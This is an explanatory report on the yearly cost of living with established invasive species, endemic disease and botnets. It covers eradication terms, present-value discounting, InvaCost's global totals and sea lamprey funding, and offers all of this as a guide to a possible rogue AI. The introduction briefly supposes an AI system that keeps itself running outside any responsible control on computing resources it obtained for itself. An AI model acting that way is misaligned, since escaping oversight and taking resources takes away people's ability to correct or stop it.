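# The recurring cost of living with established invaders, endemic disease and botnets, and what it suggests about rogue AI

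## What does a permanent control bill consist of?

Some harmful things keep spreading by themselves once they arrive. Invasive species breed and move into new areas, infections pass from host to host, and malicious software copies itself from machine to machine. Biologists call an invader *established* when it reproduces and persists without new arrivals, and epidemiologists call a disease *endemic* when it is constantly present in a population or region. Computer security has a near equivalent in the *botnet*, a network of infected computers or devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' consent. In all three fields, removing the last animal, parasite or infected machine sometimes costs more than anyone will pay. Governments, firms and households then spend money every year to control the problem, as they do with the sea lamprey in the North American Great Lakes and with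 malaria.

A similar bill could one day arise for *rogue AI*, meaning an AI system that keeps itself running outside the control of any responsible person or organisation, on computing resources it has obtained. The bills for established invaders, endemic disease and botnets are the obvious guide to what it would probably include, but they are hard to compare because their compilers count different things under the same names.

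### Eradication, elimination and suppression

Most of the vocabulary comes from public health. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives the definitions discussed at the Dahlem Workshop, a March 1997 meeting on the science of eradication. *Eradication* is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide through deliberate effort, after which control measures can stop. *Elimination* of an infection is its reduction to zero in a defined area, where health services must keep preventing its return. *Control* is the reduction of a disease to a locally acceptable level, which lasts only as long as the control measures continue.

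*Suppression* is a clearer name for that last state, because "control" can mean almost anything done about a pest. For invasive species, the usual umbrella term is "management", which IPBES, the intergovernmental science body for biodiversity, uses to cover prevention, preparedness, eradication, containment and control. Under Dowdle's definitions, only eradication ends the payments. After elimination, the money goes to watching for new cases instead of treating existing ones.

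Ecologists use "eradication" more loosely, for the removal of a species from a defined area. *The IPBES invasion-management framework supports informed decision-making for managing biological invasions* (Egawa, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) counts the clearing of rats from Isola delle Femmine, a small Italian island, as an eradication, where an epidemiologist would call it elimination. A rival proposal, published by the US public health agency CDC, would have brought medicine closer to the ecologists' usage by defining eradication region by region and letting control stop once there is no longer a risk of importation. That condition affects the budget because control must be paid for as long as the risk remains. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of malaria definitions, quotes a 1982 conference report in which elimination is "reversible by importation of infection from other areas". Rats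 can likewise return to a cleared island if a ship carrying them can reach it.

*Towards the endgame and beyond* lists "elimination as a public health issue" as a separate category, with thresholds that officials set for political reasons, such as less than one case of leprosy in 10,000 people. A country can meet that target and still have patients to find and treat every year, in which case its elimination budget pays for continued suppression.

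Governments settle for suppression when they have no tool that reaches every individual or infection, or when untreated areas keep reseeding the treated ones. Egawa and colleagues give reseeding as the likely reason many attempts against invasive mussels in connected North American lakes failed. Dowdle notes that eradication also costs more in the short term and is more likely to fail. According to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, smallpox is still the only human disease that a global campaign has eradicated. Whether eradication would be cheaper in the long run has to be calculated separately.

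A simple formula in *Towards the endgame and beyond* helps to explain why suppression has to be paid for every year. R₀ is the average number of new infections that one case causes when nobody is protected, and p is the proportion of people whom a control measure protects. Each case then causes R₀(1 − p) new ones. If R₀ is 2 and the programme protects half the population, each case causes one more and the number of new infections holds steady. If the programme stops and its protection wears off, each case again causes two, and new infections double with every round of transmission until immunity or a lack of hosts slows them. Past spending then has little lasting effect beyond a lower starting number of infections. Biological control is a partial exception. Egawa and colleagues report that releasing a natural enemy can achieve long-term suppression for the right species.

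### The parts of a yearly bill

Surveillance comes first, because nobody can treat an infestation without knowing where it is. It includes traps, blood tests, network scans and the staff who read the results. Its cost does not fall in proportion to the problem. Egawa and colleagues observe that eradicating a small population is typically inexpensive, but that the thorough surveillance needed to confirm it is gone can raise the cost substantially. A programme that has driven its target down to low numbers may therefore spend a larger share of its money on surveillance.

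Most people picture control as removal, such as poisoning or trapping animals, treating patients with drugs, and cleaning infected computers. The cost of removal depends on how many targets there are and how hard they are to reach. The first kills or cures tend to be cheap, but the last ones, in a remote stream or village, can be very expensive. This is one reason managers stop once numbers fall to a tolerated level.

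Protective equipment reduces harm but does not necessarily reduce the number of invaders. A bed net shields the sleeper and can also kill mosquitoes, while a screen on a water intake only keeps mussels out of the pipes. Households and firms buy much of this equipment themselves, so public accounts often omit spending on items such as antivirus subscriptions and power station filters.

Research is a smaller item, though it can change all the others. Dowdle points out that a disease specialists now classify as not eradicable may become eradicable with a better tool. A permanent programme also spends some of its research budget on keeping existing methods working, because insects evolve resistance to insecticides and malware developers rewrite their code.

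Administration covers planning, procurement, training, legal work and coordination between jurisdictions. This work is necessary, though it can look like overhead. When a river or a computer network crosses a border, for example, somebody has to arrange the same treatment on both sides.

The last part is *residual damage*, the loss that continues each year even when suppression is working. Lampreys still kill fish, people still fall ill, and criminals still commit fraud through infected machines. These losses fall on fishers, patients and bank customers rather than on an agency's budget, so analysts have to estimate them. In many cases they are probably larger than the other parts combined, and a total that omits them understates the cost of living with the problem.

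### Spending, budget, need and loss

Published figures for the "cost" of an invader or a disease can refer to four different quantities: budget, spending, need or loss. In an invented example, a legislature votes a budget of $25 million to control a lamprey-like pest in a given year. The agency cannot fill some of its posts, so its spending is only $22 million. A panel of experts concludes that reaching the agreed target would take $40 million, which is the need. The loss is the $60 million that the surviving animals cost fishers and lakeside towns.

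The yearly cost to society in this example is $82 million, the sum of spending and loss. Adding the $40 million would be a mistake, because the part that the legislature did not provide was never spent. Readers also need to know the target behind the estimate of need before they can treat the gap between need and spending as a measure of waste or neglect. Experts planning for a 90% reduction will name a much larger sum than those planning for 50%, and many of these experts work for the programmes that would receive the money.

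Loss can mean the damage a pest still does under a control programme or the damage the programme prevents. The $60 million is what the pest destroys with the programme in place. Without the programme it might destroy $200 million, so control avoids $140 million of damage. Advocates of a programme like to cite the avoided damage. It is a fair measure of what the money achieves, but it has to be modelled, because nobody has observed what would happen without the programme. Avoided damage also does not belong in the yearly bill, because nobody bears it.

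### One-off costs, recurring costs and inflation

A *one-off cost*, such as building a dam to block migrating fish or developing a new poison, buys a lasting result. *Recurring costs*, such as wages, chemicals and medicines, return every year because their effects wear off. Egawa and colleagues describe eradication as often a rapid, short-term and intensive effort, and control at later stages as a sustained one under limited resources. Because the two differ so much in scope and operation, the researchers left cost-benefit ratios out of their framework. They add that the ratios on earlier diagrams of this kind were based on supposition rather than robust economic evidence.

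Many purchases fall between one-off and recurring costs. A barrier that costs $100 million and lasts 40 years looks like a one-off cost, but a permanent programme will have to replace it. At an interest rate of 3%, its price is equivalent to about $4.3 million a year for 40 years, which is the figure to enter in a yearly bill. Entering the full price in the year of construction would overstate the cost of that year and understate the cost of the other 39. Few eradication campaigns are pure one-off costs either, because monitoring and border checks continue after the last animal is dead.

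Comparisons between years also need an adjustment for inflation. If a programme's budget stays at $25 million for 20 years while prices rise by 2% a year, by the end it buys only what $16.8 million bought at the start, about a third less. Economists adjust for this by restating every amount in the prices of a single year (constant or real dollars) instead of the prices paid at the time (nominal dollars). A worldwide total that mixes payments from 1980 and 2020 in nominal dollars gives the older payments too little weight and exaggerates the growth of the bill.

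### The present value of paying forever

Money due in the future is worth less than money today, because a smaller sum can earn interest until the payment falls due. The *discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which an analyst scales future payments down, and the *present value* of a stream of payments is the sum today that is equivalent to all of them. For a payment C that falls due every year forever, starting next year, the present value is

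PV = C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + C/(1 + r)³ + … = C/r.

Multiplying the series by (1 + r) gives the same series with one extra C at the front, so (1 + r)PV = C + PV, and therefore PV = C/r. Equivalently, a fund of C/r that earns interest at rate r yields C each year and never runs down. The sum is finite because the present value of distant payments shrinks towards zero. In the textbook chapter *Stock and Bond Valuation*, $2 a year forever at 10% is worth $20, and the first 50 payments account for $19.83 of that.

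If the payments grow at a constant rate g, the same steps give C/(r − g), where C is still next year's payment. In an example from LibreTexts' *Growth Perpetuities*, a flow is $100 this year and grows by 5%, so C is $105. Growth can also be negative, for instance when better tools make control cheaper each year.

The table applies both formulas to a hypothetical control programme that will cost $25 million next year.

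| Discount rate (r) | Yearly growth of the bill (g) | Present value | Share that falls in the first 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0% | about $357 million | 87% |
| 3% | 0% | about $833 million | 59% |
| 3% | 1% | $1.25 billion | 44% |
| 3% | −2% | $500 million | 78% |
| 3% | 3% | no finite value | – |

US regulators have long used the 3% and 7% rates side by side under Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations. The lower rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption, and the higher one reflects the return on private capital. A 2023 revision replaced both with a default of 2%, at which the flat $25 million bill would also be worth $1.25 billion. The government then withdrew the revision and reinstated the 2003 text, in February 2025 according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, though Cordes (2026) dates the withdrawal to January. In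 April 2025, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance for federal programmes. Within about 18 months, the same yearly bill could have been worth $357 million or $1.25 billion in official analysis without any change in the pest or the programme, so a lump sum for permanent control needs to be cited with its discount rate.

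The discount rate must also match the kind of dollars used for the bill. OMB (2026), from the US president's budget office, forecasts a nominal 30-year interest rate of 4.1% for discounting nominal payments. An earlier edition of the same appendix prescribes real rates, which exclude inflation, for payments in constant dollars. If inflation is 2%, a nominal rate of 4.1% corresponds to a real rate of about 2.1%, and a permanent bill of $25 million a year in constant dollars has a present value of about $1.2 billion. Dividing the $25 million by the nominal rate instead gives $610 million, roughly half as much.

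Assuming that the bill lasts forever is a simplification, though a less drastic one than it sounds. At a 7% discount rate, almost nine-tenths of the present value falls within 30 years, so it hardly matters whether the programme lasts a century or a millennium. But at 3% with a growing bill, more than half falls after that, when forecasts of prices, technology and the pest itself are of little use. Discounting illness and death is even more contentious. Dowdle reports that the Dahlem participants found it unclear whether and how to discount the future effects of eradication.

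The formula fails when g reaches r. With both at 3%, growth cancels discounting, and every payment in the example has the same present value of about $24.3 million. A hundred years of payments are then worth $2.4 billion, a thousand years are worth $24 billion, and the sum has no limit. If g is higher than r, each payment is worth more today than the one before it. *Stock and Bond Valuation* dismisses this case as nonsensical because nothing is worth an infinite amount of money. LibreTexts argues that r must exceed g in practice because faster growth brings more risk, for which investors demand a higher return.

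Both arguments concern assets that people choose to buy. Investors can refuse to pay an infinite price for a share, but a pest control bill grows with the pest, with wages and with resistance to the poison, and no market ties that growth to the discount rate. A control bill can therefore grow faster than r for years or decades, though not forever, because it would eventually exceed the income of whoever pays it. No fund could cover a bill that kept growing that fast, and at some point the payers would have to find a cheaper method, accept more damage or stop.

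## How much do invasive species cost the world each year?

No government or international agency keeps worldwide accounts of what invasive species cost. The global totals in news stories and policy reports come from researchers who collect published estimates, convert them to one currency and add them up. The main recent totals all draw on a single database, InvaCost, so its rules largely determine what they measure. These totals range from about $12 billion to more than $400 billion a year. In each case, researchers could identify less than a tenth of the total as management spending.

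### Building InvaCost

For *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* (2020), Diagne, Leroy and colleagues searched Web of Science (an index of academic journals), then Google Scholar, then Google for literature published up to April 2018. Their searches combined words for invasion with words for money and excluded medical terms, because doctors also call some procedures invasive. Web of Science returned 16,875 records, which a script and then manual checks cut to 1,333. Google Scholar displays only about the first 1,000 results of any search, so they could check only 992 of 668,000 hits, and they kept 310. The team found another 119 documents through Google and 634 more through reference lists, targeted searches and requests to specialists, including some on Russia and China.

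A document qualified if it was in English or French, contained at least one cost estimate and attributed that cost to invasive species alone. The team excluded studies that reported only the benefits of using an invader. Two reviewers checked each document, and a third settled disagreements. The first release held 2,419 cost estimates from 849 references, covering 343 species and 90 countries. About half came from peer-reviewed articles and the rest from grey literature, such as agency reports.

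To make the estimates comparable, the team converted them to 2017 US dollars:

cost in 2017 dollars = (original cost ÷ exchange rate) × inflation factor.

A hypothetical cost of 8 million euros in 2005, when a dollar bought about 0.80 euros, converts to about $10 million. US consumer prices rose by roughly 25% between 2005 and 2017, so the database entry would be about $12.5 million. The database also offers a conversion that adjusts for differences in price levels between countries. The global totals use market exchange rates, so a day of weeding in a low-wage country such as Kenya adds less to them than a day of weeding in Canada.

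Each entry also has a label separating *observed* costs, which an invader has actually caused in the area it occupies, from *potential* costs, which are expected in the future or in places the species has not reached. Another label rates reliability as high or low, based on documentation rather than accuracy. An estimate from a peer-reviewed article or an official report counts as highly reliable, while one from other grey literature does so only if its method is explained. Diagne and colleagues state that they did not set out to judge whether the underlying studies were realistic, so a well-documented exaggeration can be rated highly reliable.

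### Turning estimates into yearly entries

Some sources give a cost per year, while others give a total for a whole period, which researchers divide by the number of years it covers. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, give the example of a $20 million cost for 1991–2000, which becomes ten entries of $2 million. Dividing the cost evenly may assign some of it to the wrong years, but it doesn't change the total.

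Estimates with no end date are a bigger problem. Suppose a 1995 paper puts the loss from a pasture weed at $50 million a year. The loss presumably continued after 1995, but the paper cannot show for how long. An analyst who counts only one year records $50 million, while one who assumes the loss continued through 2017 records $1.15 billion over 23 years.

Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2021), in *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, counted a single year in such cases. When they instead assumed that the costs recurred, the worldwide total for 2017 came to $5.4 trillion, or about a fifteenth of world economic output. That is 33 times the highest figure they obtained by counting a single year. No other choice in this literature changes the result as much, and whether a cost recurs determines whether the bill is permanent.

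### The total for 1970–2017

The 2021 analysis excluded potential costs, entries of low reliability and entries without a known starting year. The remaining 1,319 of the 2,419 estimates add up to $1.288 trillion for 1970–2017, or a mean of $26.8 billion a year. The yearly average rose from about $0.7 billion in the 1970s to $1.2 billion in the 1980s, $20.3 billion in the 1990s and $83.3 billion in the 2000s, then fell to $29.2 billion for 2010–2017.

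Diagne and colleagues think the fall is probably an artefact of publication delays. Costs usually appear in the literature several years after they occur, so many from the 2010s had not yet been published when the searches ended. To allow for this, the team fitted several statistical models to the yearly totals, leaving out years for which they expected less than a quarter of the data to be available. According to the models, costs had more than tripled every decade, with no downturn, and reached between $46.8 billion and $162.7 billion in 2017. The paper's summary gives only the upper figure, which other writers have often repeated without the lower one.

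A reporting delay is a plausible explanation, but the models are weak evidence for it. The team assumed beforehand that costs would rise or level off, because the number of alien species worldwide keeps growing, and treated any modelled decline as a possible sign of missing data. The team also acknowledges that it cannot separate rising costs from the rising number of studies that report them.

The costs recorded in InvaCost tripled every decade, which means growth of 11.6% a year. This rate should not go into the present-value formula for a permanent annual cost, because it is well above any discount rate that governments use, and the formula then gives no finite value. Some of the growth comes from new invasions and growing trade, and some from economists studying invasions more closely. Recorded management spending grew more slowly, less than doubling each decade, or at most about 7% a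 year.

### Damage against management

Diagne and colleagues could identify $892.2 billion of the $1.288 trillion as damage and $66.3 billion as management. The remaining $330 billion or so came from entries that mixed the two or had no cost type specified.

Cuthbert and colleagues looked at management in more detail, using a later version of the database with 13,123 entries from sources in 22 languages. They kept only observed and highly reliable costs for 1960–2020 and dropped the mixed entries. Damage came to $1,130.6 billion, about twelve times the $95.3 billion for management. Adding back the less reliable and potential costs raised damage to $5,118.6 billion and management to $307.9 billion, which reduced management to 6% of damage.

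They then divided the $95.3 billion by purpose:

| Type of management | Total, 1960–2020 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before invasion (border inspection, quarantine, risk analysis) | $2.8 billion | $47 million |
| After invasion (eradication, containment, control) | $72.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Research, education and administration | $15.6 billion | $255 million |
| Mixed | $4.2 billion | about $70 million |

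Spending after invasion was thus more than 25 times spending before it. The paper argues that this reflects too little prevention, and cites the red imported fire ant in New Zealand as an example. Removing a colony near Auckland airport cost about NZ$1.4 million, while the expected loss had the ant become established was at least NZ$318 million a year. That loss is an estimate of avoided damage, but early removal would still look cheap even if the estimate were much too high.

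The worldwide ratios are less persuasive than this single case. Whether governments should spend more depends on how much damage the next dollar would prevent, and a ratio of twelve to one between damage and spending doesn't measure that. Cuthbert and colleagues suggest that spending on prevention may be low because prevention is cheap and effective, or because authorities wait until they see damage before they act. They favour the second explanation, partly because the first record of management for a species in a country came on average 10.7 years after the first record of damage.

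They also estimate the cost of this delay. In their model, the worldwide cost of invasions grows and then levels off. They assume that each dollar spent on management reduces damage by a constant amount, which they estimate at $53.50. In the model, a delay of 10.7 years adds about $1.2 trillion to costs compared with immediate action. Never managing any invader would have added $3.4 trillion.

The $1.2 trillion is a better measure of the model's sensitivity to delay than of how much money the world has lost. The calculation treats the costs in the database as if management had started at once, then works out what a delay would add. But delays were already common when those costs were incurred. The model also treats thousands of invasions as a single one, so the $53.50 of avoided damage per dollar must be an average over some programmes that achieved far more and others that achieved nothing.

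### Filling in the missing countries

InvaCost has many more entries for rich countries than for poor ones. Diagne and colleagues traced 79% of their data to North America, Oceania and Europe. In the later version, only 83 of 204 countries had any record of management costs. A missing record usually means nobody has published an estimate, and the invader may still be doing damage.

Soto, Courtois and colleagues (2025), in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs*, tried to estimate what was missing. They selected 162 species with highly reliable, observed costs for at least one whole country. For each species they modelled how much of every invaded country offers suitable conditions, using climate, terrain, road density and past sightings. They then carried the known costs over to countries where the species lives but nobody has reported a cost. One of their two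 cost models scales each known cost by the ratio between the countries' economic output, population, farmland and suitable area, with an exponent for each ratio:

estimated cost in country *i* = average over countries *k* with data of [cost in *k* × (V*ᵢ*/V*ₖ*)^γ × …].

V is one of the four characteristics, and γ measures how strongly costs vary with it. If economic output were the only characteristic and γ were 0.5, a species that costs $100 million in one country would cost an estimated $50 million in a country with a quarter of the output. The second model is a regression on the same characteristics, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the two models' estimates.

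Neither model fits closely. The better one for damage explains about half of the variation in the known costs, and the better one for management explains about a quarter. For a few small economies, such as Dominica, the estimated cost exceeds the country's annual output, and Soto and colleagues advise caution with individual results like these. They also found that damage peaks about 46 years after a species arrives, while management spending has no such lag. If that is right, today's damage reflects the trade and travel of the 1970s and 1980s, and species that arrived more recently have yet to cause most of their damage.

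Two sets of results from this paper are in circulation because the journal published a correction. Soto and colleagues originally reported in their abstract that costs were 1,646% higher than previously recorded. Applied to the $126.8 billion on record for these species, that increase gives about $2.2 trillion since 1960, or $35 billion a year. The corrected paper reports an increase of 518% and a total of $784 billion for 1960–2022, an average of $12.45 billion a year. The uncertainty range for the corrected total is $228 billion to $5,025 billion, which still includes the old figure.

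Most news coverage appeared before the correction, and journalists disagreed about what the $35 billion measured. Both it and the $2.2 trillion combine damage and management. The starting point of $126.8 billion consists of $117.7 billion of damage and $9.1 billion of management, and the 1,646% increase applies to the sum. Scimex's *The cost of some invasive species could be 16 times higher than we thought* instead described the $35 billion as money that the world had spent on managing the species, while SpaceDaily called it their average cost and attributed the $2.2 trillion to damage. In the corrected version, management accounts for $43.4 billion of the $784 billion, or about $0.7 billion a year, which is a fiftieth of the amount Scimex gave.

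Some readers also mistook the percentage for a multiple. The web address of a news page from the Doñana Biological Station, a Spanish institute that took part in the study, has "1600 times higher", though the page's text has the correct "1,600%". An increase of 1,646% makes a cost about 17 times as large. A cost 1,600 times as large would be $203 trillion, roughly twice the world economy's yearly output. The corrected paper contains a similar error. One passage still has costs "518 times higher", but the results show an increase of 518%, which makes them about six times as large.

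### Why the totals disagree

The highest widely cited figure is from IPBES, whose 2023 assessment of invasive species put the cost for 2019 at more than $423 billion. The assessment found that costs had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970, and it attributed 92% of the cost to damage and 8% to management.

| Source | Years | What the figure covers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues, corrected | 1960–2022 | 162 species, with estimates for countries lacking data | $12.45 billion (mean) |
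| Cuthbert and colleagues | 1960–2020 | Recorded damage and management, without mixed entries | $20 billion (mean) |
| Diagne and colleagues | 1970–2017 | Recorded costs, including mixed entries | $26.8 billion (mean) |
| Diagne and colleagues, modelled | 2017 | Trend, adjusted for reporting delay | $46.8–162.7 billion |
| IPBES | 2019 | Trend | over $423 billion |
| Diagne and colleagues, costs without an end date continued | 2017 | Trend | $5.4 trillion |

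Much of the disagreement comes from comparing long-run means with figures for a single recent year. A mean since 1960 is pulled down by decades with hardly any records. The number of species covered also matters. Soto and colleagues added estimates for 78 countries without data but still got the lowest figure, because they covered only 162 species, 17% of those in the database. They also left out every cost recorded for an area smaller than a country.

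The gap between the two modelled figures for 2017 and 2019 is harder to explain. At the growth rate IPBES reports, $162.7 billion would rise to only about $215 billion in two years. The rest of the gap must come from different data or modelling choices, and the database had grown considerably in the meantime. Such a large difference between two estimates of nearly the same thing is a good reason to treat all of these figures as orders of magnitude, as Diagne and colleagues recommend for their own.

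### Costs without benefits

All these totals are gross costs, with no benefits subtracted. Boltovskoy and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading estimates of economic impacts of biological invasions*, object that many introduced species also bring economic benefits, so a sum of costs alone can only be negative and is often inflated. They add that some of the money counted was spent on control that was unnecessary or harmful, and that this spending is a poor measure of the damage a species does. They argue that analysts should compare the costs and benefits of a species with what would have happened without it.

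The species list supports the objection. The supplement to *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs* includes oil palm, with about $1.4 billion of recorded damage, as well as honeybees, goats and horses. Oil palm is one of the world's main sources of vegetable oil, and farmers keep the other three for a living. InvaCost counts the harm these species do where they have escaped or spread, but not the income they bring elsewhere.

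Diagne and colleagues had explained why they left out benefits two years before this criticism. They found relatively few estimates of benefits, considered them outside the purpose of the database and suggested that somebody might build a twin database for them. In their 2021 analysis they also accepted that some invaders have neutral or positive effects on local economies. These are reasons for keeping a database of costs alone, but they don't resolve the complaint about the global totals, which many readers will take as the amount by which the world would be richer without invasive species.

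The objection weakens the damage totals far more than the management totals. A government deciding whether to remove a species needs to know what benefits it would lose. Those benefits matter less when adding up the cost of control, because an agency that sprays weeds pays the same for herbicide whether or not beekeepers benefit from the flowers.

Diagne and colleagues believe that InvaCost probably includes some avoided costs, meaning damage that was prevented, and they recommend subtracting these where a programme has gone ahead. They also warn that entries can overlap, for instance when two studies estimate the cost of the same species in the same place, so users should not simply add up the columns.

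### A few very large entries

The totals also depend heavily on a small number of species and years. In the data Soto and colleagues started from, domestic cats account for $41.3 billion of the $117.7 billion of recorded damage, or 35%. Recorded management spending is even more concentrated, with feral pigeons, the yellow fever mosquito and *Canis lupus*, the species that includes domestic dogs, making up about three-quarters of the $9.1 billion. A mistaken estimate for any of these animals could noticeably shift the worldwide figure.

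The recorded costs are also concentrated in time. About 65% of the $1.288 trillion falls in the 2000s. In Cuthbert and colleagues' data, 2004 alone accounts for $216.6 billion of damage, nearly a fifth of the total for six decades. This is probably because a few studies with very large estimates happened to cover that year, rather than because invasive species did ten times their usual damage.

The researchers who built the database have dealt with this problem in several ways. Soto and colleagues removed the largest outliers before fitting their cost models. For some of their results, Diagne and colleagues used regression methods that limit the influence of extreme values. They present their list of the ten costliest groups as an illustration of the limits of the data. The Formosan termite ranks fourth on that list based on nine estimates, and one type of honeybee is included based on only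 three.

They nevertheless preferred the mean to the median for their yearly averages. They argue that costs look low in most years because those costs haven't been properly studied, so the mean is probably closer to the truth. This is reasonable if the large estimates are sound and the small ones incomplete. But if some of the large ones are wrong, their errors carry over fully into the mean, and the reliability label doesn't prevent this.

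### How much of this is recurring management?

Very little of these totals is money that must be spent every year to suppress an invader. In Cuthbert and colleagues' data, management of every kind makes up just under 8% of recorded costs, and management after invasion about 6%. Post-invasion management comes closest to suppression, but it also includes eradication campaigns, which end if they succeed. Border inspection recurs every year, but Cuthbert and colleagues count it as spending before invasion. Research and administration include both permanent and temporary work.

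InvaCost labels cost estimates as either one-time or likely to continue. Its compilers marked an estimate as one-time whenever the source gave no clear time frame. This kept them from overstating how long costs lasted, but a count of recurring costs based on the label would be too low.

Recorded spending on suppression was probably below $3 billion a year worldwide. Recorded spending on management of all kinds averaged $4.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2020, of which about $1.2 billion was for research, education and administration. Spending after invasion never averaged more than $2.8 billion a year in any decade.

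The true amount is certainly higher, perhaps several times as high. Most countries report nothing, published costs rarely include the salaries of permanent staff, and the strict filters remove more than two-thirds of the management spending in the database. Applying the 8% share from IPBES to its $423 billion would give about $34 billion a year, though that figure is at least as uncertain as the modelled total. Even then, suppression would be a small part of the cost of living with invasive species. Most of the cost is residual damage, the part researchers know least about.

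## What do lamprey and mussel control cost each year, and who pays?

Costs are often better documented for single programmes than for the world as a whole. Two invaders of the North American Great Lakes make a useful comparison because their control is funded very differently. A public programme controls sea lampreys, on a budget that the US and Canadian governments approve each year. There is no such programme for zebra and quagga mussels in the lakes. Power stations, water suppliers and factories each pay to keep their own pipes clear, so finding the total cost requires asking them.

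### The lamprey budget

The sea lamprey is a parasitic fish from the Atlantic that spread across the Great Lakes through shipping canals. A single lamprey can kill up to 40 pounds (18 kg) of fish. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which the United States and Canada created by treaty in 1954, plans lamprey control. The US Fish and Wildlife Service and Canada's fisheries department carry out most of it under contract.

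The United States pays 69% of the cost of lamprey control and Canada pays 31%, and the two treaty partners share the commission's other costs equally, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Restoring Full Accountability for Resources and Governance*. A Daily News editorial, *War against sea lamprey expensive but worth the money* (2026), traces the 69:31 ratio to each country's share of the lakes' surface area and of historical fish harvests.

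*Great Lakes Provisions in the FY 2027 House Appropriations Bills* (Eastman, 2026) lists a US appropriation of $52.4 million for the commission in fiscal year 2026. Of this, Congress reserves about a fifth for Lakes Champlain and Memphremagog, which lie east of the Great Lakes, and $1 million for grass carp. *Great Lakes Provisions in the FY 2026 House Appropriations Bills* (Eastman, 2025) gives the matching figures for 2024.

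| US money for the commission ($ million) | 2024, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, president's request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole appropriation | 50.0 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Lakes Champlain and Memphremagog | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Grass carp | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Left for other Great Lakes work | 38.5 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 43.5 |

The president's 2027 request appears to cut funding by a quarter. Most of the difference is money for the two eastern lakes, and the remaining Great Lakes work would lose about 5%.

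Canada's contribution is smaller but easier to break down. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission asked the Canadian government for C$19.6 million for 2024/25. Of this, C$13.15 million was for lamprey control and research, C$4.77 million for other fishery research and C$1.68 million for coordination and administration.

If Canada's C$13.15 million is 31% of the cost of lamprey control, the total is roughly C$42.4 million, or about US$31 million at the 2024 exchange rate of roughly 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar. The United States would owe about US$21 million of that and Canada just under US$10 million.

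The estimate is probably a little low. Under the same formula, the US would have paid about $26 million for all the commission's Great Lakes work, but Congress provided $38.5 million in 2024 after the deductions in the table. Some of the extra money, roughly $12 million, pays for barriers and buildings, for which Canada's submission included no money. Even if all the extra money went to lamprey work, the yearly cost would be about $43 million.

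### Has the bill been growing?

The Daily News states that the cost of lamprey control has "grown exponentially" over nearly seven decades because of inflation, wider treatment and more expensive chemicals. Older figures suggest much slower growth over the past twenty years. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Fish and Wildlife Continues to Battle Destructive Sea Lamprey* (2002) put spending at $15–16 million a year. The commission's spokesman, Marc Gaden, told Michigan Public in 2015 that it was about $20 million.

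In 2024 prices, those amounts are about $27 million and $26 million. The 2024 estimate of $31 million includes research and is about $26 million without it. The real cost of suppressing lampreys has therefore hardly changed since 2002, or has risen by about 2% a year if the higher figure of $43 million is right.

The commission used to spend a larger share of its money on lampreys. GAO's *Financial and Management Practices of the Great Lakes Fishery Commission* (1998) found that about 90% of the budget went to lamprey management and research in 1995–97. The share was 67% in the Canadian request for 2024/25.

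### When one partner underpays

A shared budget depends on every payer. The commission's executive secretary, Robert Lambe, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans that Canada had not paid its full share since 2000. He calculated that the shortfall had reached $70 million by 2022, or about $3 million a year. In November 2021, an $8.8 million gap in Canadian funding prevented the commission from setting its programmes, which had never happened before. A year later, the American commissioners suspended talks with their Canadian colleagues.

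The quarrel was partly over which Canadian department should handle the money. The fisheries department received the funds from Parliament, did the field work and decided how much to pass on. The commission wanted the foreign ministry to take over the funds, as the State Department does in the United States. Fisheries officials denied any conflict of interest and said they kept only what lamprey control required.

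Canada has since agreed to pay about C$19.5 million a year until 2026–27, and the commission has accepted that it will never recover the $70 million. Because that money was needed but never spent, it doesn't count toward the yearly cost of control, but the fish that lampreys killed as a result of the shortfall do.

### What the money buys

Lamprey larvae live in stream beds for three to six years before they swim down to the lakes and start feeding on fish. Crews can kill them in the streams with *lampricides*, chemicals that are far more toxic to lampreys than to most other fish. One treatment can kill several years' worth of larvae, so crews can then work elsewhere for a few years.

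In its submission to Canada, the commission planned for about 110 tributaries to be treated each year. A single budget line of C$11.07 million covered crews, chemicals, equipment and the surveys used to choose which streams to treat. Scaled up to both countries, that is about US$26 million, or some $240,000 per tributary treated. The cost varies widely between tributaries because a big river needs much more chemical than a small creek.

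Canada spends another C$2.07 million a year on research. Much of that goes to alternatives to lampricide, such as scents that lure or repel lampreys, in case the animals evolve resistance. According to CKNX News Today's *Great Lakes sea lamprey crackdown enters new 5-year phase*, trials of traps, electrical barriers and sterile males on four tributaries of Lake Huron freed $400,000 worth of lampricide work. The commission moved that work to other streams, so the trials increased lamprey control without changing the budget.

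Michigan Public's *Invasive sea lamprey numbers declining across nearly all Great Lakes* (2026) gives 20,211 adult sea lampreys in Lake Michigan, 29,602 in Lake Huron and 29,767 in Lake Superior. These are index values that cover only part of each population, so they are easy to misread as totals. *Sea Lamprey Control in the Great Lakes* (Barber and Van Kempen, 2025) reports the same index for the previous year. Applying its conversion factors to the Michigan Public figures gives total populations of about 38,000, 85,000 and 138,000 adults.

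The commission's partners also set a target for lamprey numbers in each lake, based either on years when fish had an acceptable number of wounds or on a set reduction in lampreys. In the latest count, Michigan and Huron were below their targets, but Superior had almost three times its target of 10,000. The present budget is therefore too small, at least by the programme's own targets.

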